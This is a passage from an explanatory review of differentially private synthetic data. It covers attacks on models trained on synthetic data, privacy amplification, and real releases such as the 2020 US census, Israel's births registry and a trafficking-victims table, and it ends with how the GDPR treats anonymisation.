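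Guesses of newcomers' income had a precision of 0.1452 whether the model was trained on real, synthetic, swapped or randomly changed data, so the model's predictions seem to have had almost no effect on them. The model gave away little about people outside the data, probably because gender, age and income are only loosely related to moving house once the other details are known. Slokom and colleagues expect the strength of that relationship to matter, so the result would not carry over to a model that predicts lung disease.

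### What an average can hide

An earlier study of the same model, *When Machine Learning Models Leak* (Slokom, de Wolf and Larson, 2022), reported instead that training on synthetic data gave no protection. Its attacker already had some people's full records and trained a separate model on them to guess the hidden attributes. For people in the training data, this attacker guessed gender correctly 62% of the time with the released model and 61% without it. Because the released model helped so little, the attack can't show much about whether synthetic training data makes that model safer.

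The researchers later replaced the attack and corrected the paper. In *When Machine Learning Models Leak*, Slokom, de Wolf and Larson (2023) used the version of model inversion that uses only predictions, and concluded that the model trained on synthetic data leaked as much as the one trained on real data or slightly less. The averages barely differ. For gender, the attack's precision on people in the training data was 0.516 with the model trained on real data and 0.498 with the one trained on synthetic data.

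The counts behind these averages differ much more than the averages do. The table shows how many of the 2,904 targets in each group had only one value that produced the right prediction, and how often that value was the true one.

| Training data and targets | Gender | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data, people in the training data | 92 of 92 | 37 of 38 | 37 of 37 |
| Real data, newcomers | 148 of 281 | 16 of 72 | 24 of 58 |
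| Synthetic data, people in the training data | 35 of 79 | 7 of 17 | 6 of 27 |

When the model was trained on real data, the attack gave a definite answer for only 92 people, 3% of the targets, but those answers were almost always right. The attacker can tell who these people are, because for everyone else either several values fit or none does. There are so few of them that their near-certain exposure barely changes the average. For people outside the training data, definite answers about gender were right about half the time, no better than chance. Training on synthetic data lowered the accuracy for people in the training data to 44%, so it removed this form of exposure even without a formal guarantee.

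### The private version that predicted nothing

Slokom and colleagues also trained the model on a table from DP-CTGAN at ε = 3. It predicted "stays" for all 77,495 people in the 2015 test data. They didn't run the inversion attacks on it, so the study doesn't measure how much a working model trained on private synthetic data would leak. An attack that uses only predictions would have learned nothing from this model, because its prediction is the same whatever value the attacker tries.

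| Training data | Movers correctly identified, out of 13,225 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2,548 | 83.2% |
| Synthpop (no guarantee) | 2,597 | 83.2% |
| CTGAN (no guarantee) | 70 | 82.9% |
| DP-CTGAN, ε = 3 | 0 | 82.9% |

The failure barely shows in overall accuracy, because 83% of people did not move. CTGAN did nearly as badly without privacy noise, so the noise was not the main cause. The result is consistent with the poor record of GANs on tables and is weak evidence against private synthetic data in general. Training on a table from AIM or MST might have produced a useful model, but the study did not include either.

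### Attacks on models trained on synthetic images and text

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, attacked models trained with four methods, none of them differentially private, that replace private images with a selected subset or with synthetic ones. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and mislabelled some of the photographs they were trying to detect. A model has to memorize a mislabelled photograph to reproduce its label, so these photographs stand in for the most exposed people in a dataset. The last column shows the share of mislabelled photographs that the attack correctly identified as training data while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of photographs not used in training.

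| Training method | Model accuracy | Photographs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, no protection | 94.8% | 100% |
| Selected subset of real images | 92.6% | 72.9% |
| Generated images labelled by a model trained on real ones | 92.1% | 43.4% |
| Images from a diffusion model | 82.6% | 12.7% |
| Small synthetic set built up from public images | 80.4% | 0.2% |
| Real images with DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | 90.4% | 9.3% |
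| Real images with DP-SGD, tuned for privacy | 83.3% | 0.4% |

Zhao and Zhang concluded that none of the four offered a better trade-off than DP-SGD. The small synthetic set built from public images came closest. It leaked slightly less than DP-SGD tuned for privacy, but it was three points less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train.

The 43% figure shows why it is dangerous to label synthetic data with a model trained on real data. The final model never saw a private image. It learned from generated images and the outputs that a "teacher" model, trained on the private images, gave for them. One generated image looked nothing like a mislabelled photograph, but the teacher's outputs for the two were almost identical (correlation 0.999). Information the teacher had memorised about the photograph could therefore pass to the final model through an image that looked unrelated.

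A low detection rate did not always mean that the private images were protected, either. When one method started from private images instead of public ones, the attack detected only 1.5% of the photographs, but the synthetic images used to train the released model visibly reproduced the private ones.

Archbold, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis*, considered the case where an organisation publishes only the final model and withholds the generator and the synthetic data. They trained a classifier on synthetic photographs of protests, where exposure could put real people at risk. An attack that could only query the classifier correctly determined whether a photograph was in the original data 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 59% to 62% for a classifier trained on the real photographs.

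That improvement is smaller than it looks. With the stricter of two settings, the attack found 23% of the photographs in the original data, compared with 62% for the classifier trained on real photographs. But the photographs it flagged were about as likely to be in the original data, at 62% compared with 63%. In the test, the photographs in the original data came from one collection and the rest came from another, so some of the attack's success may reflect differences between the collections. The generator was not differentially private. Archbold and colleagues tried a private GAN, but its images were too poor to train a classifier on.

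*SYNBENCH* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for synthetic text, includes differentially private generators and tests attacks on classifiers trained on the synthetic text. On a dataset of about 5,000 social media posts about drug side effects, three membership attacks scored AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61 against a classifier trained on private synthetic posts at ε = 2. The same attacks scored 0.51 to 0.57 against a classifier trained directly on the real posts with differential privacy at the same ε. Sun and colleagues conclude that training on the synthetic posts left this classifier more vulnerable.

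Both results are far below the AUC of about 0.88 that ε = 2 permits, so neither violates the guarantee. The difference between them is also uncertain. The attacks scored only 0.45 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, against a classifier trained on the real posts without privacy protection, which should have been the easiest target. Errors of about 0.05 therefore seem normal in this test, and the gap between the two private classifiers is not much larger. On a collection of financial news, training on synthetic data did worse against one attack and better against the other two.

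The guarantee also does not cover the public text used to pretrain a generator's language model, either for the generator or for any model trained on its output. Sun and colleagues estimated that 9.5% of the drug posts, which researchers must sign an agreement to obtain, also appear in a public collection of web text. If the language model had memorized a post during pretraining, ε would not limit its reappearance.

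### Which tests apply to private tables

| Study | Data | Was the generator private? | Did the researchers attack a working model trained on its output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slokom and colleagues | Table | Synthpop no, DP-CTGAN yes | Only with Synthpop |
| Zhao and Zhang | Images | No | Yes |
| Archbold and colleagues | Images | No | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Text | Yes | Yes |

None of these studies attacked a working model trained on a differentially private table, so the case for releasing such a model rests mainly on the proof and on the results of attacks against the tables. An attacker who has the table can train the same model on it, so the best possible attack on the model can't do better than the best possible attack on the table. Membership attacks on MST tables did little or no better than guessing at ε = 1, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model trained on such a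 table would reveal little about participants.

### Whether withholding the generator strengthens the guarantee

A publisher who releases only synthetic rows, or only a model trained on them, withholds the generator's internal parameters. Withholding them can't weaken the privacy guarantee, because of the post-processing property of differential privacy. If it strengthens the guarantee, researchers call the effect privacy amplification.

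*Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (2025) gave the first formal proof, for a simple generator based on linear regression, that releasing synthetic data while hiding the model can strengthen privacy. The gain appeared only when the publisher released far fewer rows than the model had dimensions. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) showed that the gain can persist with unlimited rows, even though one would expect an attacker to average out the randomness and recover the parameters.

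In the smallest case, the generator has a single parameter. The program calculates a number v from the real data, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to get V, and produces each synthetic value by multiplying V by a fresh random number from a bell curve centred on zero. An attacker with unlimited synthetic values can work out their spread, and so the size of V. The attacker can't learn the sign of V, because the values are positive and negative equally often whatever V is.

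Suppose v is 0.5 with a patient's record and −0.5 without it. An attacker who sees V can guess whether the record was included with 69% accuracy. An attacker who sees only synthetic values, even infinitely many, can do no better than chance, because the size of V has the same distribution in both cases. Now suppose v is 101 with the record and 100 without it. V is practically certain to be positive, so its size reveals V itself, and withholding V gives practically no protection. With more parameters, the synthetic rows reveal the products of the parameter matrix with itself, and the same reasoning applies.

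Pierquin and colleagues prove that the privacy gained by keeping the generator secret can last no matter how many rows the publisher releases, and that it depends on how large the parameters are relative to the noise. They also prove that without a limit on the parameters there is no gain in the worst case. A publisher who keeps the generator secret therefore can't claim a smaller ε without also proving a limit on the parameters and hiding the random numbers used to generate each row. A program with a fixed random seed, like one that auditors found in a published package, would fail to hide those numbers.

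The proofs cover linear generators. Pierquin and colleagues also audited variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress records and rebuild them, and report that the measured leakage supports the theory beyond the linear case. MST and AIM, by contrast, generate rows that follow the noisy counts as closely as possible, so a large table reveals much of what the generator measured. The audits that found no leakage from MST's tables are poor evidence of amplification, because a badly chosen attack rule may explain the result.

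### Accuracy, and what it lets people infer

A useful model, like a useful table, lets people draw inferences about others. If the clinic's model predicts lung disease well for new patients, a landlord can enter a tenant's details and get an equally good prediction about her. Publishing the model may make this easier than publishing a table, since the landlord doesn't have to analyse the data.

The clinic can still limit these inferences by restricting who may query the model, or by leaving out inputs that it doesn't want people to infer. If smoking is not an input, an employer can't run the inversion attack on it. The danger also varies with the subject. The Dutch model's predictions about moving house, for example, revealed almost nothing about newcomers' incomes.

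Showing that the model is accurate requires real data, and publishing the result can reveal information about the people in that data. Suppose the clinic sets aside 1,000 patients before it runs the generator and later tests the finished model on them. It adds Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 to the number of correct predictions. The noise has a scale of 10, so it shifts the published accuracy by more than three percentage points only one time in 20. The patients in the synthetic table keep their original guarantee because the test doesn't use their records, and the patients set aside have a guarantee of ε = 0.1.

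The model that always predicted "stays" shows that overall accuracy is not enough. If 100 of the 1,000 test patients have lung disease, the clinic also needs to report how many of those 100 the model finds. With the same noise, the reported share would be off by more than 30 percentage points one time in 20. Reducing that error to three points takes ε = 1, ten times as much, and the clinic would have to use that much again for each new version of the model it tested on the same patients.

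## Published datasets and the legal test for personal data

Three well-known releases of differentially private records have ε values of 9.98, 12 and 19.61. The general formula rules out very little at those values, so the publishers also relied on the design of their generators, checks before release, and most attackers' limited knowledge.

### The 2020 US census

The Census Bureau made its 2020 tables from synthetic records. Its TopDown algorithm counts people by characteristics such as race and voting age at each geographic level, from the whole country down to single blocks, and adds random noise to the counts. It then chooses non-negative whole numbers that are close to the noisy counts and add up from one level to the next, and creates synthetic person records to match. State population totals stay exact, so ε does not cover them.

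The Bureau first ran the program on the 2010 census and asked the public to test the results. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, examined files made at ε = 4.5 and ε = 12.2. The average voting precinct was off by 33 people at the lower ε and 18 at the higher, and the program tended to make racially mixed areas look less mixed. After a month of public comment, the Bureau raised ε to 19.61 and changed how the program fits its counts. In the congressional districts the team studied, the largest error fell from about 2,160 people to about 320, but the factor e^ε rose about 1,600-fold, to 328 million. This ε covers all the redistricting data, whereas the ε of 10.6 that Kulynych and colleagues analysed covers only the state-level data.

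The earlier method, swapping, exchanged some households between neighbouring areas. The Bureau attacked its own 2010 tables by reconstructing individual records and matching them to five commercial databases, and it recovered the race of 17% of respondents. That experiment was a main reason the Bureau replaced swapping. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), most of them Bureau staff, point out in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* that the Bureau published the source code of the 2020 program, while it had kept the details of swapping secret.

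### Predicting race from a name and an address

Kenny and colleagues posed the main challenge to the new method by predicting the race of North Carolina voters. The state records the race that voters report, so the team could check every prediction.

They used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a technique that expert witnesses use in voting-rights cases because most states don't record race. It combines two sources:

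P(race | surname, block) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(block | race).

The first term comes from a national table of surnames by race, and the second from the census counts for each block. Suppose 60% of people with a voter's surname are White and 40% are Black, so the name alone would suggest "White". The voter lives in a block with 5 White and 45 Black residents, in a state with 7 million White and 2 million Black residents. The score for "White" is 0.6 × 5/7,000,000. The score for "Black" is 0.4 × 45/2,000,000, which is 21 times as high, so the prediction becomes "Black" with 95% probability. If noise changed the block's counts to 8 and 42, the probability would fall only to 92%.

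The table shows how often the method guessed wrongly. The last row comes from the team's later paper, *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022).

| Block data used | Last name | First and last names | First, middle and last names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 census, protected by swapping | 15.1% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Differentially private, ε = 4.5 | 15.6% | 12.5% | 10.3% |
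| Differentially private, ε = 12.2 | 15.1% | 12.0% | 9.9% |
| Differentially private, ε = 19.61 | 15.5% | 12.4% | 10.2% |
| None | 40.9% | 27.5% | 19.0% |

Differential privacy barely affected the predictions. Errors were even slightly higher at ε = 19.61 than at 12.2, perhaps because the Bureau's final changes favoured accuracy in larger areas over accuracy in blocks. The block data improved the predictions a lot, but the 40.9% figure overstates how much, because about 70% of the voters are White and guessing "White" for everyone would be wrong only 30% of the time.

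In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (June 2021), ten specialists responded to the working paper. They took the equal accuracy as evidence that the new data were fit for use, since the predictions relied on population patterns that differential privacy is meant to preserve. They added that the old method had been roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses.

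The dates in the experiment support the specialists. Kenny and colleagues used block data from the 2010 census to predict the race of people on the 2021 voter roll. Anyone who had moved into a block since 2010 was not in its counts, so a correct guess about them was population inference. Even for a voter who had lived there since 2010, removing her record from the example would lower the probability only from 95.5% to 95.4%, though her record would matter much more in a block with one or two residents. Separate results for people who had moved and people who had stayed would have provided something like a control group, but Kenny and colleagues did not report them.

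In their 2022 paper, Kenny and colleagues agreed that accurate prediction does not violate differential privacy, and said some of the language in their working paper had been too strong. They argued instead that the public may care about absolute disclosure risk, the chance that someone can work out a person's details by combining the release with whatever else they know. By that measure, the census exposes people. For one voter, adding the block data changed the estimated probability of their true race by a factor of more than 1,000. The average factor was about 2 for White voters and 14 for Asian voters.

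JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, argued in a 2022 report that because everyone is supposed to be in the census, nobody is harmed when others learn that their record is there, and that the Census Bureau should worry instead about what people can infer. This is a good objection to judging a census by membership attacks. But differential privacy also limits how much the published data can depend on what a person wrote on the form, so it still gives some protection when membership is no secret.

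Jarmin and colleagues compared three ways of measuring risk against a list of requirements, and absolute risk met the fewest. One requirement was that a measure should not rate a release as risky if it contains no information. Absolute risk can fail this requirement, because a person whose surname already reveals their ethnicity has a high risk even if the Bureau publishes random numbers. The with-and-without comparison behind differential privacy met the most requirements, but not all of them.

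Kenny, McCartan and colleagues replied in *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations* (2024) that the Bureau was wrong to distinguish inference from reconstruction, because reconstructing records from tables is also a form of statistical inference. They added that the attack the Bureau had used to justify the new method did not measure disclosure as its officials now defined it.

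That criticism is fair, because recovering the race of 17% of respondents does not show how many of those guesses depended on the respondents' own records. But it does not show that the 2020 method failed. The method protects what a person reported, but it cannot hide the ethnic make-up of a block while publishing it. The Census Act seems to require protection only for what a person reported, since it forbids any publication "whereby the data furnished by any particular" person can be identified, and a voter's neighbours furnished most of the data used to make a prediction about her.

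### Where the method stands for 2030

The Bureau may no longer use this method in new products. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, issued an order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), that forbids adding random values to any statistical product. The Bureau must instead use coarsening, such as rounding and grouping, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) states that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. The ban does not affect data already published, including the 2020 census, and Bureau staff may still use other methods in working papers and journal articles.

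Columbia Gorge News reports that, before the order, the Bureau's plan for 2030 called for research into improvements to the 2020 method and alternatives to it. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, co-signed by other researchers, makes the stronger claim that the Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again. The Bureau now intends to publish a demonstration product in mid-2027, and its earlier plan included a dress rehearsal in 2028.

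The department's stated reason is accuracy. One critic of the 2020 method, a fellow at the Center for Renewing America, a policy organisation, wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction". Kenny and colleagues found errors in small areas that give this complaint some basis. But coarsening also loses detail, and it does not always protect people's privacy.

Dwork and her co-signers illustrate the problem with a county that has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The statistical agency publishes only totals that cover two businesses at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two businesses in South Bend employ 29 people, the two breweries employ 32, and the two publicly owned businesses, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, employ 21. The last two totals add up to 53, which counts the North Bend brewery twice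 and each South Bend business once. Subtracting the South Bend total of 29 leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 employees. Exact totals can be combined in this way however coarse they are, and the only other remedy the agency may use is to withhold some of them.

Bureau officials have since conceded that the rule will prevent them from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users expects less privacy, less usable data, or both.

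Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reports a plan to drop the questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, which would remove the block data behind the race predictions. Georgetown CCF's *Data privacy concerns could mean less race and ethnicity data* (2026) describes a 2025 strategy document that proposed republishing "corrected" 2020 census results without differential privacy. If that happened, the 2020 guarantee would still apply to the first release but would no longer protect anyone whose exact counts appeared in the second.

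### Israel's registry of live births

In February 2024 Israel's Ministry of Health published a synthetic table of births in 2014, with 165,915 rows and six columns: the month, the mother's age, the number of children she had had, the week of pregnancy, and the baby's sex and weight. Hod and Canetti helped to design the release and describe it in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024). It is differentially private with ε = 9.98 and δ = 0. It leaves out twins and other multiple births, so nearly every mother has a single record.

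With the published age and weight bands, the six columns allow 230,400 different rows, more than the number of births. If the ministry had published the real registry with names removed, many of the less typical births would therefore have had unique rows. A colleague who knew a woman's age and her baby's birth month might have been able to find her row and read the rest of it.

The ministry treated the type of generator, its settings and the width of the bands as options to try. A δ of zero excludes generators that need Gaussian noise, such as the standard versions of MST and AIM, but allows PrivBayes. Each candidate table had to pass tests set by the ministry's specialists, for example on the largest error in any marginal and in group averages.

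Testing many candidates against the real registry and keeping a good one would normally use more privacy budget with every attempt. Hod and Canetti avoided this with a method by Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar. The program tests candidates with noisy checks and may stop at random after any attempt. It publishes the candidate that passes and nothing about those that failed. The whole search uses only a small multiple of the privacy budget for one attempt, however many attempts the program makes. The ministry could therefore check quality against real data and still include the checks in its stated ε, which vendors who filter tables by exact similarity scores can't do.

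The ministry added two requirements that concern trust more than mathematics. Officials worried that the public would see synthetic rows as fake, so the design measures whether the rows can be paired one to one with similar rows in the real data. They also insisted that no synthetic row be unique, even though the rows describe no real people. The program meets this second requirement by altering the synthetic table without consulting the registry again, so it uses no additional privacy budget. Hod and Canetti call the absence of unique rows "face privacy", because it meets people's expectations of what protected data look like whether or not it stops an attack.

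Several offices, including the ministry's legal department, reviewed the release. But the paper's list of later improvements shows that the method wrongly calculated how much one record could change one of the quality checks. Underestimating that amount would make the noise too small, and the audits of other software found similar faults. Readers could learn about the mistake because the method was published in detail.

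### Trafficking victims

The International Organization for Migration, a UN agency, and Microsoft released a differentially private synthetic table of trafficking cases in December 2022. It describes about 17,000 victims and the people who exploited them, with ε = 12 and a δ of about six in a million. Microsoft's generator counts short combinations of attributes, such as a victim's sex, age group and type of exploitation, adds noise to the counts and assembles rows from combinations that remain common enough. It can also publish the noisy counts, so analysts can check how well the rows match them. A 2021 release did not use differential privacy and relied on leaving out rare combinations.

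A trafficker who could tell that a particular woman was in the table would learn that she had been in contact with an organisation that helps victims. At ε = 12, the odds that she is in it can rise by a factor of about 163,000. If the trafficker began by thinking there was one chance in 100,000 that she was in the data, the privacy guarantee alone would allow that belief to rise to 62%. The actual risk is probably far lower, because the generator publishes only counts for short combinations of attributes and few people have suitable auxiliary data. But a better attack could weaken those protections, whereas a smaller ε would limit every attack.

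### Why the lack of a known breach is weak evidence

There seem to be no published attacks on either the Israeli table or the trafficking table. This is limited reassurance, because outsiders cannot tell when an attack has worked.

| Release | ε | Who could check a guess about a named person |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 US census | 19.61 | Anyone, for the race of voters in six southern states |
| Israeli births, 2014 | 9.98 | The family, its doctors and the ministry |
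| Trafficking victims | 12 | The victim and the organisations that helped her |

The race predictions could be tested only because public voter files list the self-reported race of about 40 million Americans. A researcher who guessed that an Israeli woman had given birth prematurely would have no lawful way to check the guess.

Jarmin and colleagues write that the argument "there have been no breaches so far" is often demonstrably false. They also note that someone who exploits a breach has no incentive to report it, that the Census Bureau generally does not confirm suspected breaches, and that one provider of census records forbids users to claim that they have identified someone.

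An attacker can sometimes tell which reconstructed records are likely to be right without outside confirmation. Travis Dick and colleagues, whose work Damien Desfontaines discusses on the blog *Ted is writing things*, repeated a partly random reconstruction of census records many times and ranked the records by how often they appeared. An attacker could therefore know which guesses to act on without the public knowing.

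Outsiders can learn more when the original records are public. Maurya and Priyanshu (2025), in *When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs*, tested a synthetic collection of financial documents that its publisher generated from company filings at ε = 8. They found phrases, dates and transactions that appeared linkable to outside sources. They give few results, and the collection is text rather than a table. The privacy guarantee also applied to each document separately, so for a company with ten filings it weakened to ε = 80.

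### What NIST advises buyers and publishers to check

A reader has to judge a release by how its publisher made it. NIST's 2025 guidelines on evaluating differential privacy claims, Special Publication 800-226, arrange the relevant facts as a pyramid. The top layer contains the value of ε and the unit of privacy, meaning whether the guarantee covers a person, a household or a single event. The layers below cover the choice and correctness of the algorithm, and the base covers the security of the real data and the decision to collect them. A small ε gives little protection if a lower layer fails, for example if the program has a bug or someone steals the original table.

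For the census, the unit is one person, so a household of four has a guarantee of ε = 4 × 19.61, or about 78, which is too weak to mean anything in practice. For the Israeli table, the unit is one birth, and the reported calculation error belongs to the layer on correctness. In the trafficking table, each extra record would weaken a victim's guarantee, so an assessment should check whether one victim could appear in several organisations' files.

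Attacks are still useful alongside NIST's guidelines because they can reveal a faulty program that looks correct on paper, and NIST also runs the attack exercise in which Golob and colleagues competed. Whether a table is legally personal data depends on whether people can be identified, not on ε, so the guidelines do not settle that question.

### Singling out, linkability and inference

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about a person whom someone can identify by means "reasonably likely" to be used, but not to anonymous information. A clinic that makes a synthetic table from patients' files is always processing personal data, so it needs a legal basis. It is harder to determine whether the finished table is still personal data.

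In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities, acting as the Article 29 Working Party, published an opinion on anonymisation that names three risks. Singling out means isolating one person's record. Linkability means connecting two records about the same person or group. Inference means deducing an attribute, with significant probability, from other attributes. A method that prevents all three yields anonymous data, and one that doesn't needs a fuller assessment of the risk of identification. The opinion says that under differential privacy each of the three "may not" still be a risk, but it gives no value of ε.

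A differentially private synthetic table protects well against singling out if its ε is small. A row that happens to match one real patient does not isolate her, because the generator could have produced it without her record. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2020 that differential privacy prevents a formal version of singling out, while rules that only require each row to resemble several others generally do not. Israel's ban on unique rows is such a rule, so its legal value is mainly that it makes the data look protected. At ε near 10 the proof guarantees much less, and a publisher would also need evidence from attacks on the data.

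Linkability is also a limited problem within one synthetic table, since no row corresponds to a real person. The table might still help someone match two outside files, one of smokers and one of lung patients, by showing which combinations are common, but most of that help comes from population patterns. Repeated releases are a greater concern because their privacy budgets add up.

The legal wording and differential privacy treat inference differently. Read literally, the 2014 definition would cover the landlord who raises his estimate of a tenant's risk of lung disease from 10% to 30%, and it would certainly cover race predictions that are right 90% of the time. It would then cover nearly every useful statistic. A narrower reading fits the law better, because the GDPR protects information that relates to an identifiable person. A published rate for smokers doesn't relate to any particular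 smoker, but when the landlord applies it to his tenant and writes the result in her file, he creates personal data about her and takes on the GDPR's duties. On this reading, the clinic still has to prevent inferences that depend on a patient's own record, which the memorization gap measures.

The list does not mention membership, meaning whether a person's record is in the original data. In a lung clinic's data or a table of trafficking victims, membership is itself the sensitive fact, so a publisher who tests only for the three listed risks, as toolkits such as Anonymeter do, could miss the most serious one.

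### Identifiable by whom

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the Board had not told these people that Deloitte would receive their data.

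The court held that whether coded data are personal data for a given holder depends on whether that holder has means reasonably likely to identify the person. It also held that Deloitte's inability to identify the people who commented did not remove the Board's duty to inform them, because that duty depended on the Board's own position when it collected the comments, and the Board could identify them.

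A synthetic table is further removed from the original data than the coded comments were, because no key connects its rows to patients. If the clinic gives the table to one research team under a contract that forbids attacks, the judgment supports treating it as anonymous in that team's hands. Publishing it online is different, because the court has also said that data can count as personal for an organisation that passes them to others who can identify people. A public table is open to insurers, former partners and anyone else with detailed knowledge of a patient, so the publisher has to consider the best-informed person who might plausibly try to identify a patient.

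In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself reasonably identify the person, and it would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify them. This might make it easier for someone who receives a synthetic table to publish it, but it would help the clinic less, since the clinic holds the real records. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the change, arguing that it went beyond the court's rulings. They were also reviewing their guidance on anonymisation in light of the judgment.

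A 2026 legal study of synthetic health data arrives at a practical version of the same test. Two of its researchers, Vibeke Binz Vallevik and Serena Elizabeth Marshall of the assurance company DNV, explain it in SYNTHIA's *Navigating the Grey Zone*. They ask what additional data an attacker could obtain, what the attacker would gain, and how much time, money and skill the attack would take. They conclude that synthetic data can very often count as anonymous, but that this depends on who holds it. They would like regulators to set clearer thresholds because uncertainty makes hospitals reluctant to share data.

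The legal test and ε can lead to different conclusions. The clinic's table at ε = 10 might pass the test, since attackers rarely hold another clinic's records and would gain little from a weak guess. The trafficking table has a similar ε, but some people have a strong motive to find particular victims, so the same technical evidence should carry less weight.

Vallevik and Marshall say that assuming an attacker with access to all possible data is not meaningful. That is reasonable for a table that stays with one hospital, but riskier for a public one, because the publisher can't withdraw it when circumstances change. The effort an attack requires can also fall quickly. MAMA-MIA cut the computing time for an attack on MST tables from days to minutes. A legal assessment made before the faster attack would have overestimated the effort required, but the limit set by ε would have stayed the same.
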